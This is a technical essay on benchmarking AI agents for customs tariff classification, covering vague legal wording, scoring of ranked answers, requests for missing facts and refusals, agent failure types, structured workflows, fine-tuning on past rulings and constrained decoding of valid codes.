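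The greatest danger is in translating words that need judgement into code. One DeonticBench appeal concerns a bond that someone posted to guarantee that a foreign national would appear when summoned. Under the law, the breach must be "substantial", considering its extent, whether it was intentional, whether the person acted in good faith, and what steps they took to comply. The reference program treats the extent of the breach as significant whenever the foreign national isn't produced, and it never weighs the other factors. It returns the right label for this appeal, but it would treat an honest accident the same way. Likewise, if a tariff program used a fixed definition of "of a kind used for cycles", an agent would be marked wrong for weighing the evidence as CBP does.

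## Testing vague wording when experts may disagree

A program can mark answers about baggage fees because the rules leave little to judgement. But two competent classifiers can disagree about whether a lamp is "of a kind used for cycles" and choose different headings, and exact-match scoring counts one of them as wrong. If two codes were equally defensible for each of HSCodeComp's 83 borderline products, a flawless classifier would match about half of those labels and score about 93% overall.

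### What to measure near a boundary

Even a vague phrase has clear cases, and ordinary accuracy works for those. A test builder might call a case clear when at least nine of ten classifiers agree on it. For the rest, the useful comparison is with the spread of the classifiers' answers. Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, give a formula for how divided a panel is:

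```
d = 4m(1 − m)
  = 4 × average of x(1 − x)  +  4 × variance of x

  x = one rater's answer: 1 for yes, 0 for no, 0.5 for undecided
  m = the average of x over all raters
```

The result is 0 when everyone gives the same firm answer, 0.84 when the panel splits seven to three, and 1 when it splits evenly. The second line separates disagreement among the classifiers from each classifier's own indecision. If five classifiers say yes and five say no, *d* is 1 and all of it comes from the variance. If all ten say they can't decide, *d* is also 1, but all of it comes from their indecision, perhaps because the listing omits a fact.

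An agent can report doubt too, if the prompt asks for the probability that a randomly chosen classifier would say yes. The Brier score, which squares the gap between a forecast and the outcome, rewards an honest answer. When a share *s* of classifiers say yes and the agent states a probability *q*, its expected penalty is:

```
(q − s)² + s(1 − s)
```

The penalty is lowest when *q* equals *s*. If seven of ten classifiers say yes, an agent that states 70% receives a penalty of 0.21, and one that states 100% receives a penalty of 0.30.

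The test builder can check stability separately by shuffling the listing's attributes, swapping the order of the candidate headings, or asking whether the lamp is *not* bicycle equipment. None of these changes should affect the code. Repeating the identical prompt shows how much the answers vary without any changes, and only variation beyond that counts against the agent. Stability means little without accuracy on clear cases, because a model that always chose the same heading would be perfectly stable.

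### A graded test with a bicycle lamp

Take the clip-on lamp sold to cyclists and runners. The test builder keeps the listing fixed except for one sentence, which gives the share of owners of such lamps who use them mainly on bicycles. The question is whether the lamp is of a kind used for cycles. Ten US classifiers answer all seven versions, and three models answer each version 20 times, starting a new conversation each time. These numbers are invented:

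| Share of use on bicycles | Classifiers saying yes (of 10) | Model A (of 20) | Model B (of 20) | Model C (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 40% | 3 | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| 50% | 5 | 0 | 9 | 6 |
| 60% | 7 | 20 | 18 | 15 |
| 75% | 9 | 20 | 20 | 8 |
| 90% | 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Models A and B each switch from mostly no to mostly yes once, between 50% and 60%. Model C switches between mostly no and mostly yes five times, so more use on bicycles sometimes makes it less likely to answer yes, which no sensible reading of the phrase could justify. On the four clear versions (10%, 25%, 75% and 90%), A and B are right every time and C is right in 82.5% of runs.

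Comparing the models with the classifiers' spread gives a different ranking. Model B's share of yes answers differs from the classifiers' by an average of 9 percentage points, Model C's by 16 and Model A's by 19, so the erratic model looks closer to the experts than the consistent one. This ranking underrates Model A, because each classifier probably has a single crossing point too, and the gradual rise in their column comes from ten people drawing the line in different places. An agent doesn't need to reproduce that spread in its choice of code, but its stated confidence should reflect it. If Model A reports near certainty at 60%, it is overconfident.

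Some reversals will be due to chance. With 20 runs per version, a drop from 14 to 6 is unlikely to be chance, but a drop from 11 to 9 could easily be. Ten classifiers are a small panel, since a five-to-five split is compatible with anything from 24% to 76% of the profession saying yes. The classifiers should see the versions in random order, mixed with unrelated products, so that they don't notice the pattern and make their answers consistent.

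A model can respond in the right direction to each change and still draw the line in the wrong place. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) makes a similar point about earlier research on legal judgements. That research mostly checked whether models' and people's judgements shifted in the same direction, but policymakers would probably rely on the level of the judgements. A test on the tariff should check both the direction of each shift and where the model draws the line. It should also include a series without percentages, because real listings rarely have them and CBP considers more than use. That series could vary the size of the straps, the picture on the box or the department where shops sell the lamp.

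### The same phrase inside an exclusion

In heading 8513, a classifier needs the phrase about cycles to work out what the heading leaves out. To see whether this makes the phrase harder to apply, a test builder can write one heading for "lamps of a kind used for cycles" and another for "portable lamps, except those of a kind used for cycles". An agent might do worse on the second heading simply because it handles exclusions badly. The test therefore also needs both headings with a precise condition, such as "fitted with a handlebar bracket". Suppose these are the error rates on clear cases, again invented:

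| Condition | In the description | In an exclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | 4% | 9% |
| Vague | 12% | 27% |

Moving the condition into an exclusion adds 5 points to the error when the wording is precise and 15 when it is vague. The 10-point difference estimates the interaction between the exclusion and the vague wording. Without the precise wording as a control, the estimate would have been 15 points.

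However, the estimate depends on the scale. The exclusion multiplies the error rate by 2.25 in both rows, so a test builder who compares ratios would find no interaction. A better benchmark is the error rate we would expect if exclusions and vagueness caused mistakes independently. The agent would then be right in 0.88 × 0.91 / 0.96, or 83%, of the cases with a vague exclusion and wrong in 17%, well below an error rate of 27%. Test builders should choose the benchmark before they see the results, because the choice can change the conclusion.

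Estimating the interaction also takes many cases. With 100 independent cases in each cell, the margin of error is about plus or minus 13 percentage points, and bringing it below 10 takes about 170 cases per cell. Using the same lamps in all four cells would usually reduce this margin. For borderline lamps, the distance from the classifiers' share can replace the error rate, but the classifiers must then answer both versions, because they too may read a phrase more narrowly in an exclusion.

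### How models read vague terms

Nobody seems to have published either test with tariff wording. The closest evidence on ordinary meaning comes from insurance. In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) tested 15 models on 138 scenarios based on real policies, wording the question nine ways for each scenario. More than 1,300 Americans had answered the same scenarios for an earlier study, about 30 per scenario. In one scenario, a sculptor fills a bath with paint, the bath cracks, and the paint damages the house. The policy covers a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people did.

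Three of the models gave the same answer to all 138 scenarios when asked a plain yes-or-no question. Answers were the same across all nine wordings in only 9 of 2,070 combinations of model and scenario. This count exaggerates the models' inconsistency, because some wordings reverse the meaning of "yes", such as a question about whether one disagrees that John is *not* covered. A model that always said yes and always picked the first option would give one answer on five wordings and the opposite answer on the other four. GPT-4, which best matched human answers, gave the same answer to at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. The study has no comparable figure for people, so it can't show whether they would have been more consistent.

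When the question was a plain yes or no, GPT-4's probabilities followed the split in human answers moderately well, with an R² of 0.60 (1 would be a perfect fit). They predicted the majority's answer in 83% of scenarios, compared with 61% for always answering that the policy pays. The 83% is slightly inflated because the researchers used the human answers to set the cut-off.

GPT-4 is now an old model, but in 2026 Petersen and colleagues collected new human answers to similar scenarios and tested GPT-5. According to Purushothama and colleagues, GPT-5 with reasoning was fairly robust to rewording but still matched people's answers poorly. Other recent results on wording are mixed. *Beyond Expert Benchmarks* rewrote legal questions in everyday language, both calm and distressed, and found that the effect on three frontier models ranged from almost none to marked. In *Too Fast, Too Shallow*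 (2026), 19 models got fewer than 70% of 196,000 evaluations of constitutional reasoning right, and logically irrelevant features heavily influenced their answers.

#### Typical answers, but less variety

In *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026) asked roughly 250 people what amount would be "reasonable" in 25 legal situations, such as how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a flat. They also put the questions to 26 models, 20 times each. The models' answers mostly fell within the human range, but the spread of answers differed significantly between people and models on 20 of the 25 questions, usually because the models' answers varied less. Most models gave 24 hours for the landlord's notice, and at least half of all model answers for the price of a demonstration permit were exactly $50.

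Models may sometimes have recalled a rule instead of making a judgement. When asked how long the government may hold an immigrant before removal, people gave a median answer of 10 days and models gave 90, and US law sets a 90-day removal period. A tariff test could have the same problem if a model recalls a ruling on a similar lamp. Patel and colleagues also found that models allowed more time than people did for traffic stops, waits before trial and bans on working for a competitor. Clustered answers can therefore share a bias, and adding models to a panel won't remove it.

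*Silicon Formalism* (2026) compared how GPT and human judges decided a legal dispute over an accident under either a firm rule or a looser standard. GPT followed the law equally often under both, whereas the judges followed the rule more often than the standard. GPT's consistency is an advantage when the law clearly favours one answer, but in a borderline case it may hide a judgement call that a classifier should detect.

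#### Different models, same principle

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, also tested how models interpret the written principles that AI companies use to guide model behaviour. They adapted 56 principles from those for Anthropic's Claude and had five open-weight models judge whether chatbot replies complied with each one. For 20 of the principles, the models gave conflicting judgements in more than half of the scenarios. For the principle that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", they did so in over 85% of scenarios.

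If each of the five models independently departed from the usual answer only 13% of the time, at least one would dissent in about half of the scenarios. He and colleagues then tested 12 interpretive approaches, such as a narrow or a broad reading, on the five most divisive principles, telling all the models to follow the same approach each time. Disagreement usually fell, though some approaches helped little. The US rule about principal use is a similar instruction, so a tariff test should give it to both the agents and the classifiers. Otherwise, the two groups may be answering different questions.

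In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) had models decide which of two replies better satisfied a principle. Different models agreed 73% of the time, but repeated runs of the same model agreed only 81% of the time. Most of the disagreement between models would therefore probably have appeared if one model had simply been run again, so repeated runs are a necessary baseline.

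Models are not yet a good substitute for a panel of human classifiers. Dong and colleagues had a model play 30 people with different views and apply 20 university speech policies to real controversies. The researchers ranked the policies by how much the simulated people disagreed, then compared that ranking with one based on real people. The correlation was 0.48, on a scale where 1 means the same order. Asking a model directly about each policy's ambiguity worked much worse. A test builder could use simulated disagreement to look for borderline products, but not to label them.

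### Whether the answers are evidence of meaning

Some American judges have already consulted models. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) describes how Judge Kevin Newsom used ChatGPT to test the meaning of "landscaping" and "physically restrained". According to Purushothama and colleagues, Newsom argues that because models train on everything from dissertations to comment threads, they can usefully predict how ordinary people use words. In a later case, he gave models a more modest role, alongside dictionaries and other traditional tools.

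The best evidence for this view is that models often agree with the public. In Eric Martínez's study, based on decided US cases, GPT-4 sided with the majority of laypeople on 78% of the questions, and on 83% of those with a clear majority. Martínez concludes that models can match public consensus at least as well as courts do. Purushothama and colleagues accept that their own figures are broadly similar, but they think judges should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about a fifth of the time and gives no reliable sign of when.

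Critics also worry that a litigant could keep rewording a question until the model gave the desired answer. Jonathan Choi generated 2,000 paraphrases of each of five contract questions and found that the answers varied considerably with the wording. Supporters reply that a method only needs to be harder to misuse than the alternatives, and that a lawyer can also choose whichever dictionary helps their case. A court could also fix a set of wordings in advance and report all the answers. The GPT-5 result weakens the objection about wording but strengthens another, that a model can give consistent answers that differ from what most people think.

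Even if a model answers consistently, its answer may not reflect what the words mean. Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) that no experiment can show whether using a model to interpret legal wording is correct, because nobody has a ground truth for legal meaning. Purushothama and colleagues add that models may be imitating what people write *about* words, in dictionaries and online discussions, rather than summarizing how people use them.

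Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, created a ground truth by removing a negotiated term from real contracts and asking readers to predict it from the rest. Laypeople were right about half the time, twice the rate expected by chance, while experienced lawyers were right 59% of the time and models 88%. The models were nearly perfect when the hidden term was commercially normal, but right only about 60% of the time when the parties had chosen something unusual. When Arbel and Hoffman rewrote contracts so that the remaining text pointed to a different term, the predictions changed to match, so the models weren't just defaulting to standard terms.

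This is a good answer to the claim that nobody can test such methods, but it applies only to contracts where the parties did write a term. In the clip-on lamp case, no term has been hidden, and the drafters of heading 8512 may never have considered a lamp for both cyclists and runners, so there may be no original answer to recover.

For the tariff, how well models track ordinary usage matters when the question is whether people would call an article a toy or a blanket. It matters much less for "of a kind used for", because under the US test of principal use, evidence from buyers and shops matters more than what the words suggest to most people. An agent should therefore be compared with customs classifiers who have the same evidence, but no published study seems to have done this.

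### Letting an agent rank, ask or decline

When a single missing fact would decide the customs code, an agent should ask for it. For example, if a shirt's listing doesn't say whether the cloth is knitted or woven, a simple question is more useful than a ranked list of codes. When the facts are complete but experts still disagree, another question is unlikely to help, so the agent should rank the defensible codes and give a reason for each. Declining to choose a code makes sense when the listing contradicts itself and nobody can check the product, or when the stakes justify asking the customs authority for a ruling.

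The two parts of the panel formula help to tell these situations apart. When individual classifiers are unsure, this suggests a missing fact, while firm but opposite answers suggest a dispute about the rule. Dong and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Chen and Zhang in which extra context reduced the first kind of doubt and discussion reduced the second. Using the same remedy for every case tended to reduce one kind of doubt but increase the other. Labellers should therefore be allowed to answer "can't decide" if they name the fact they need.

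Scoring must not make refusal a safe default. One possible scheme is:

| Response | Clear case | Deciding fact missing | Classifiers divided |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code | 1 if right, −2 if wrong | −1 | 0 if defensible, −2 if not |
| List of the defensible codes | −½ | 0 | 1 |
| Request for the deciding fact | −½ | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | −½ | 0 | 0 |

A list of codes that includes an indefensible one should count as a refusal, and so should a question about an irrelevant fact. On a clear case, an agent with probability *p* of having the right code has an expected score of 3*p* − 2 if it answers. This is higher than the −½ for refusing whenever *p* is above 50%.

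Suppose a test has 60 clear cases, 20 with a missing fact and 20 that divide the classifiers. An agent that always refuses scores −30, and one that lists every defensible code each time scores −10. An agent that always gives one code, is right on 80% of the clear cases and picks a defensible code on the divided ones scores 4. A more discriminating agent might score as follows:

- On the clear cases, it answers 45 correctly and 5 wrongly and refuses 10, for 30 points.
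- It asks for the deciding fact in 14 of the cases that lack one and guesses in the other 6, for 8 points.
- It lists the defensible codes for 12 of the divided cases and gives one defensible code for the other 8, for 12 points.

It scores 50 out of 100 in total, although it gets fewer clear cases right (45) than the agent that always answers (48).

The penalties should reflect how serious mistakes are. An importer who faces a fine for a wrong code might set the penalty at −5, which raises the confidence needed to answer a clear case from 50% to 75%. But the agent that always gives one code would then score −32, slightly worse than constant refusal, even though it classifies most of the clear cases correctly. With such heavy penalties, the test builder should also report the share of clear cases the agent answered and its accuracy on them.

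## Finding where a decision fails and what changes help

An agent that misreads a shirt's fibre needs a different remedy from one that misses an exclusion or makes up the last two digits of a code. The experiments described earlier estimate how often each cause occurs across a whole test. To find the cause in a single case, a test builder has to go through the agent's recorded steps. Suppose an agent classifies the car horn, which belongs in 8512, and leaves this invented record:

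| Step | What the agent recorded | Can it still reach 8512? |
|---|---|---|
| Facts | Electric horn, 12 volts, loud | Yes |
| Search | Headings 8512, 8518 and 8531 | Yes |
| Rules | Quotes the exclusion in 8531 | Yes |
| Heading | Chooses 8531 | No |
| Subheading | Chooses 8531.80 | No |

The agent's list of facts left out the bracket for a car's engine bay, so the agent may have had no reason to think the horn was for a car. That omission may explain why it dropped the correct heading at the fourth step, although the error looks like a misapplied rule because the agent had the exclusion in front of it.

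Rerunning the agent from the first step with the bracket added would show which of the two explanations is right. If it chooses 8512, the missing fact caused the error. If it still chooses 8531, the test builder can supply heading 8512 and check whether the remaining steps are correct. Each rerun has to be repeated several times, but the results are better evidence than the agent's own explanation.

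### Six types of failure

Lan and colleagues sort the mistakes of HSCodeComp's agents into six types:

| Type | What the agent does | Published example |
|---|---|---|
| Premature decision | Commits to a heading before it has enough evidence | Camera half-case: the first search already names heading 4202 |
| Information misprocessing | Overlooks or misreads a product detail | PVC stickers classified as printed matter |
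| Lack of domain knowledge | Doesn't know something a specialist would know | Gloves titled "nitrile" but listed as PVC |
| Wrong rule application | Misses or misuses a relevant rule | Diabetic alert bracelet classified as imitation jewellery |
| Reasoning hallucination | Gives a plausible reason that is false | Forklift safety cage (Grok DeepSearch) |
| Unnecessary self-correction | Replaces a right code with a wrong one | Forklift safety cage (Gemini Deep Research) |

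These types are a useful list of things to look for, but they don't show what usually goes wrong, because Lan and colleagues chose the examples themselves and give no counts. They also assume the label is right. The bracelet is their only detailed example of a misapplied rule, and its label is probably in the wrong chapter. The half-case's label is also doubtful, so the agent's early decision may have been correct.

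A reviewer who knows that an answer was wrong can also mistake ordinary behaviour for a fault. In two cases that Lan and colleagues present as successes, SmolAgents named a subheading in its first search, 6109.90 for a T-shirt and 8424.20 for a paint spray gun. It committed at least as early in these cases as in the search for the half-case, yet both final codes matched the labels. A fairer method would be to have two people sort a random sample of records, including successful ones, without seeing the labels. The test builder could then check whether early commitment is more common when the answer is wrong.

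### The forklift safety cage

One HSCodeComp product is a steel safety cage for use with a forklift, with four small wheels for moving it on the ground. Four systems gave it four different codes:

| System | Code | How it saw the cage |
|---|---|---|
| SmolAgents | 8431.20.0000 (the label) | A part, because it is "solely or principally" for forklifts |
| Gemini Deep Research | 7326.90.8688 | An optional accessory and not a part, so an article of steel |
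| Grok DeepSearch | 8428.90.0290 | A machine that gives the forklift a new function |
| Manus | 8427.90.0020 | A complete work platform, with the wheels as its mobile base |

Only SmolAgents and Gemini disagreed about the wording of the rules. Grok DeepSearch and Manus misunderstood the product before they reached the question of parts. Grok DeepSearch compared the cage with clamps and rotators, which have their own mechanisms, and Manus mistook the wheels for a vehicle's chassis.

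Lan and colleagues criticize Gemini for dwelling on a "secondary legal nuance", the difference between a part and an accessory, instead of asking whether the cage is solely or principally for forklifts. But under Note 2 to Section XVI, the "solely or principally" test applies only to parts, so a classifier must first decide whether the cage is a part. The tariff distinguishes parts from accessories. For example, heading 8522 covers "parts and accessories" of recorders, while heading 8503 covers only "parts" of motors and generators. Heading 8431, the labeled answer for the cage, also covers only parts.

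Gemini may still have been wrong, since an attachment that fits only forklifts could reasonably count as a forklift part. A customs ruling on a similar cage would help settle this. But Gemini's answer addressed a relevant question, and "unnecessary self-correction" is a poor description of it, because the published account doesn't show that Gemini ever chose 8431 and then switched.

Rerunning the test with added facts or rules could distinguish these errors. The test builder could tell Grok DeepSearch and Manus that the cage has no mechanism and that its wheels are only for pushing it around. Any remaining error would then be more likely to concern the rules. For Gemini, the test builder could add a rule that attachments made only for one type of machine count as parts. If Gemini then chose 8431.20, its reading of "part" was the reason for its original answer.

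In Lan and colleagues' other four-way comparison, of a cylinder shock absorber, the errors are mainly factual. Gemini and Manus mistook the force-absorbing device for a motor and chose heading 8412. Grok DeepSearch treated it as a simple metal fitting. SmolAgents matched the label, a residual line for machine parts. Because SmolAgents was right in both comparisons, neither shows what its mistakes look like.

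### Reasoning longer, voting and reflection

Giving an agent more time to think might seem an obvious remedy for a misapplied rule. Lan and colleagues tried several versions of this with GPT-5 agents, without product images. WebSailor, which normally writes long passages of reasoning, did better when they cut the reasoning down:

| Change | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Products gained or lost |
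|---|---|---|---|
| WebSailor: moderate instead of long reasoning | 35.44% | 37.34% | +12 |
| WebSailor: no written reasoning before tool calls | 35.44% | 40.82% | +34 |
| SmolAgents: self-reflection added | 42.72% | 42.57% | −1 |
| SmolAgents: web pages added | 42.72% | 42.09% | −4 |

The gain of 34 products is statistically significant unless the two WebSailor runs disagreed on more than about 280 products, so it is probably real. The gain of 12 could easily be due to chance.

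Lan and colleagues attribute WebSailor's losses to "reasoning drift", in which an agent that reasons at length without checking the rules starts to invent constraints or misread the product. Their two published cases suggest a simpler explanation, that WebSailor had the right subheading but recalled the wrong code within it. For a man's polyester T-shirt, it recalled 6109.90.1050, the line for women's T-shirts, as the men's line and searched for rulings to confirm it. For the paint spray gun, it recalled a code for simple piston pumps and answered without searching.

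In these cases, WebSailor relied on memory for digits it should have looked up. The version without written reasoning calls its tools directly, so it may have scored higher because it looked up more codes. Scores at the heading and subheading levels would help test this, but Lan and colleagues report only the ten-digit results. There is no evidence that shorter reasoning made WebSailor better at applying rules.

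Lan and colleagues also ran SmolAgents up to 16 times on each product and took the most common answer, but the improvement was negligible. Voting corrects mistakes that vary from run to run, but not those an agent makes consistently. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of being right on 40% of products and a 10% chance on the rest, where it usually makes the same mistake. A single run would average 42% accuracy, and a vote of 15 runs would score about 40%. If the agent instead had a 60% chance of being right on every product, the same vote would raise its accuracy to at least 79%. The negligible improvement therefore suggests that SmolAgents mostly repeated its mistakes. Wrong labels would have the same effect, because a correct answer would be marked wrong however many runs agreed on it.

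A system can also count votes separately for the heading and for the digits that follow, but this may produce a code that no run proposed. Suppose five runs return 8512.20, 8512.30, 8512.40, 8531.80 and 8531.80. Heading 8512 wins by three votes to two, and the most common ending is 80, but subheading 8512.80 doesn't exist. To avoid this, the system should count endings only from runs that chose the winning heading.

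Lan and colleagues tested self-reflection by having SmolAgents evaluate and revise its own work. It got one fewer product right overall, but they don't report how many answers it corrected or how many new mistakes it made, and both numbers could be large. The small drop after adding web pages could also be due to chance, though they attribute it to marketing text on the pages.

All these tests used GPT-5, so they show only how some 2025 agents behaved. Newer models may make better use of extra reasoning or a second look.

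### A fixed order of work

Zhang and colleagues took the choice of steps away from the model. Before classifying anything, they sorted the clauses in the Chinese tariff's notes by type and linked each heading to the notes that govern it. Their workflow then has six stages. One of their examples is a pack of hydrogel films for phone screens, made of the plastic TPU:

1. **Extract the facts.** The model records the material (TPU), the form (thin self-adhesive film) and the use (protecting phone screens). It sets aside marketing terms such as "anti-blue-ray".
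2. **Retrieve headings.** One search matches words and another matches meanings, and software merges the two rankings into about forty candidates. For the film, these include three plastics headings (3919, 3920 and 3926) and heading 8517, for parts of phones.
3. **Make a shortlist.** The model compares the candidates using only the heading texts and keeps about ten, including the three plastics headings.
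4. **Apply the notes.** Software loads the section and chapter notes for the shortlist. The model may demote a heading because of a single exclusion, and it must then commit to one heading and give reasons for and against it. For the film, it chooses 3919, which names self-adhesive plastic film.
5. **Choose a subheading.** The model applies GRI 6 and chooses 3919.90, because the film isn't in narrow rolls.
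6. **Score and cite.** The model returns up to three codes with confidence scores, arguments for and against, and quotations from the rules.

The record clearly shows which decisions matter. In the description that Zhang and colleagues quote, the seller never says that the film is self-adhesive. The model inferred this at the first stage, probably correctly, and its choice of 3919 depends on that inference. The workflow also unnecessarily cites GRI 3(a), the preference for the more specific heading. Heading 3926 is residual, so it can't cover goods that belong in 3919. 3919.90 still seems to be the right code, though it doesn't match HSCodeComp's label.

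#### Where the workflow goes wrong

The workflow got 75.0% of headings and 64.2% of subheadings right on HSCodeComp. For the 158 products with a wrong heading, Zhang and colleagues traced where it lost the reference heading:

| What happened to the reference heading | Products |
|---|---|
| The search never found it | 35 |
| The model dropped it from the shortlist of ten | 3 |
| The model dropped it after reading the notes | 16 |
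| The model kept it but ranked another heading first | 102 |
| The final scoring overturned it | 2 |

If the search had found all 35 missing headings, and the later stages had handled them as well as the others, heading accuracy would have risen to about 79%. Correctly ranking the 102 headings that were found but misranked would have raised it to 91%. The model's main weakness was therefore in comparing headings and notes it already had. This counts against Zhang and colleagues' view that language models fail mainly because the right part of the tariff is missing from the prompt.

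Some of the 102 ranking errors may not be mistakes. For the screen film, the workflow ranked the reference heading lower for a good reason. In the audit described earlier, Zhang and colleagues judged that the rules favoured their system's answer on 96 products. The workflow had the right heading but the wrong subheading on only 68 products, so at least 28 of the 96 must be among the 158 heading errors. They don't report how many of the 96 were ranking errors.

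Of the 34 products where the auditors upheld the label, Zhang and colleagues describe five recurring patterns without giving counts. Two involve telling similar products apart, such as synthetic stones from rhinestones, or watch cases from other watch parts. The others look more like trouble with rules:

- The name of a plastic outweighs its form.
- A part goes to a general heading for parts, contrary to the section notes.
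- A residual heading beats a more specific one.

One example of the first pattern is the polylactic acid filament that Zhang and colleagues use to explain why ordinary prompting fails. Their own workflow classified the filament by its polymer, which shows that a model may not use the right note even when it is in the prompt.

The workflow's small lead over SmolAgents with GPT-5 (72.1% versus 62.4%) could be due to chance, and the two systems ran different models. A better comparison would run the workflow's model, Qwen3.6-plus, in both systems with the same rule text. Withholding the notes at stage 4 would then show how much they help the model choose between headings. For now, the workflow most clearly helps with retrieval and producing valid codes, since it picks subheadings from an index instead of writing them from memory.

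### Following exclusions automatically

Zhang and colleagues propose a more systematic use of the network of exclusions between chapters. Their workflow currently uses those links only through its search and ranking steps. A program could store them as a graph, with headings as points and exclusions as arrows. For the lamps and horns, part of the graph would look like this:

```
8531  -- covered by 8512? -->  8512
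8513  -- lighting equipment covered by 8512? -->  8512
8512  -- lamp or light source of 8539? -->  8539
```

If an agent proposed 8531 for the car horn, software would prompt it to check whether 8512 covers the horn and then whether 8539 does, which would lead the agent to 8512. For the clip-on lamp sold to cyclists and runners, the agent would get the right question from the graph but would still have to decide whether the lamp is of a kind used for cycles.

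This would mainly improve retrieval, because an agent that found one heading would also see the headings linked to it. It could also improve rule application by making the agent address each exclusion. The most obvious candidates for improvement in the workflow's results are the 54 products whose reference heading the search missed or the model dropped. But a graph can help only where an exclusion connects the reference heading to one the agent found.

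When an exclusion doesn't name a destination, as with electrically warmed clothing, whoever builds the graph must work out where its arrow should lead. Priority rules also need arrows, and the software must detect loops so that it doesn't follow them forever.

### Training a model on past decisions

Another approach is to train a model on many past classifications. Yuvraj and Devarakonda trained LLaMA-3.3-70B, an open-weight model, on the CROSS rulings in their ATLAS dataset. They tested it on 200 other rulings:

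| Model | Six digits right | Ten digits right | Ten digits right, given the right six |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3-70B before training | 20.7% | 2.1% | 10% |
| GPT-5 with reasoning | 55.5% | 25.0% | 45% |
| ATLAS (LLaMA after training) | 57.5% | 40.0% | 70% |

(The counts for the untrained model imply that it was scored on about 140 cases instead of 200.)

ATLAS beat GPT-5 by only four cases at six digits, which could be chance, but its lead of 30 cases at ten digits is much too large to be chance. Its advantage over GPT-5 is therefore in the national digits, which depend heavily on knowing the US schedule. GPT-5 apparently had no copy of the schedule to consult, so a search tool might have closed much of the gap.

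Training greatly improved LLaMA's six-digit score. The model may have learned to apply the rules better, or to predict which headings CBP tends to use for which products. Any wording from the answers left in the test descriptions could also have helped. The model that wrote those descriptions also wrote the explanations in the training data after seeing the code, so ATLAS learned from reasons written to fit a known answer. Yuvraj and Devarakonda score only the codes, so their results don't show whether ATLAS's explanations are sound.

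Lan and colleagues got a very different result when they trained a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, on 175,000 rulings to predict the ten-digit code directly. It scored 0.16%. They don't name the test set, but one right answer among HSCodeComp's 632 listings would give that figure. They conclude that direct prediction is infeasible because the schedule has more than 19,000 codes and most are rare.

If the test set was HSCodeComp, rare codes can't fully explain such a low score. The benchmark's 13 most frequent codes cover 171 listings, so at least one of them covers 14 or more, and always returning that code would score at least 2.2%. The trained model may have had a technical fault or learned obsolete codes from old rulings. ATLAS also predicts a code without working down the tariff in separate steps, and it got 40% right. ATLAS is a larger model and was tested on rulings, so the two scores aren't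 directly comparable, but they don't support rejecting direct prediction altogether.

### Allowing only valid codes

Software can prevent a model from making up a code by limiting the digits it may write. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Trie Constraints and Hierarchy-Aware Semantic Alignment for HS Code Prediction*, use a trie, a tree that stores every valid code by its opening digits. After 8512, for example, the next digit can only be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 9. If *z* is the model's score for each digit, the software calculates:

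```
P(digit d) = exp(z_d) / sum of exp(z_k) over the allowed digits k
```

All other digits have a probability of zero. This guarantees a valid code but not a correct one. If a model starts the car horn's code with 8531, the constraint will give it a valid subheading of the wrong heading.

Kim and colleagues tested 11 small models, with up to 14 billion parameters, on cargo descriptions from the Port of Busan in South Korea. The table gives six-digit accuracy for all 11 models on average and for Gemma-2-9B, the best after training:

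| Method | Average | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| No training, no constraint | 14.02% | 21.77% |
| No training, constraint | 11.30% | 31.32% |
| Trained to pick a whole code from a list | 27.65% | 38.69% |
| Trained to write digits, with the constraint | 62.65% | 70.11% |
| The same, with extra training on the hierarchy | 63.98% | 71.61% |

Without training, the constraint helped Gemma but lowered the average. LLaMA and Phi models tend to write several digits at once, such as "012", and the constraint allowed only one at a time. LLaMA-3.1-8B's score fell from 11.28% to 1.54%. A DeepSeek model also did badly because it normally reasons before answering and the constraint forced it to start with a digit.

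Training made a much larger difference. Kim and colleagues didn't test models trained to write digits without the constraint, so the results don't show how much the constraint contributed after training. The extra training, which brings the model's internal representation of each description closer to those of its chapter and heading, added 1.33 points.

The 27.65% and 62.65% results come from the same models and data, so the gap between them is better evidence against picking whole codes from a list than Lan and colleagues' 0.16%. Of the 2,012 subheadings in the data, 1,576 had fewer than ten examples. A model that picks whole codes has to learn each of these almost separately, while one that writes digits can use what it has learned about the chapter and heading.

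The port had no official codes for the cargo, so Kim and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to produce the labels. As they acknowledge, all of these scores measure the small models' agreement with Gemini, not their legal accuracy. If Gemini misapplies a rule, a small model that makes the same mistake is marked correct.

### Stopping, or asking for the missing fact

In the same experiment, drops in Gemma's confidence usefully signalled missing information. For a shipment described only as Pirelli tyres, with no vehicle type, Gemma gave each of the first four digits a probability of at least 99%. Its confidence fell to 33% at the fifth digit, which separates car tyres from bus and lorry tyres. For another shipment, described as frozen neckbones with no animal named, its confidence fell at the fourth digit.

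Kim and colleagues used these drops to shorten doubtful codes. If confidence fell below 60% at the fifth or sixth digit, for example, the system returned only the heading. This threshold shortened 1,017 codes, about a fifth of the test set. It removed wrong digits in 508 cases and right ones in 360. In the other 149, the digits that remained were already wrong. Shortening a code shows a user where to start checking, but it doesn't improve how the system applies the rules.

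An agent could use the same signal to decide when to ask a question, such as what kind of vehicle the tyres fit. But the agent can't tell from low confidence alone whether it lacks a fact or faces a vague rule. Its confidence about the clip-on lamp might be low even with a complete description.

*Knowing When to Ask* treats the US tariff as a tree of more than 30,000 categories and studies agents that can ask for help as they work down it. One of its measures, information-seeking effectiveness, is the share of help requests after which the agent's next step is on the correct path. This measures whether the help was useful more directly than final accuracy does, because an agent may use good help at one step and then go wrong at another.

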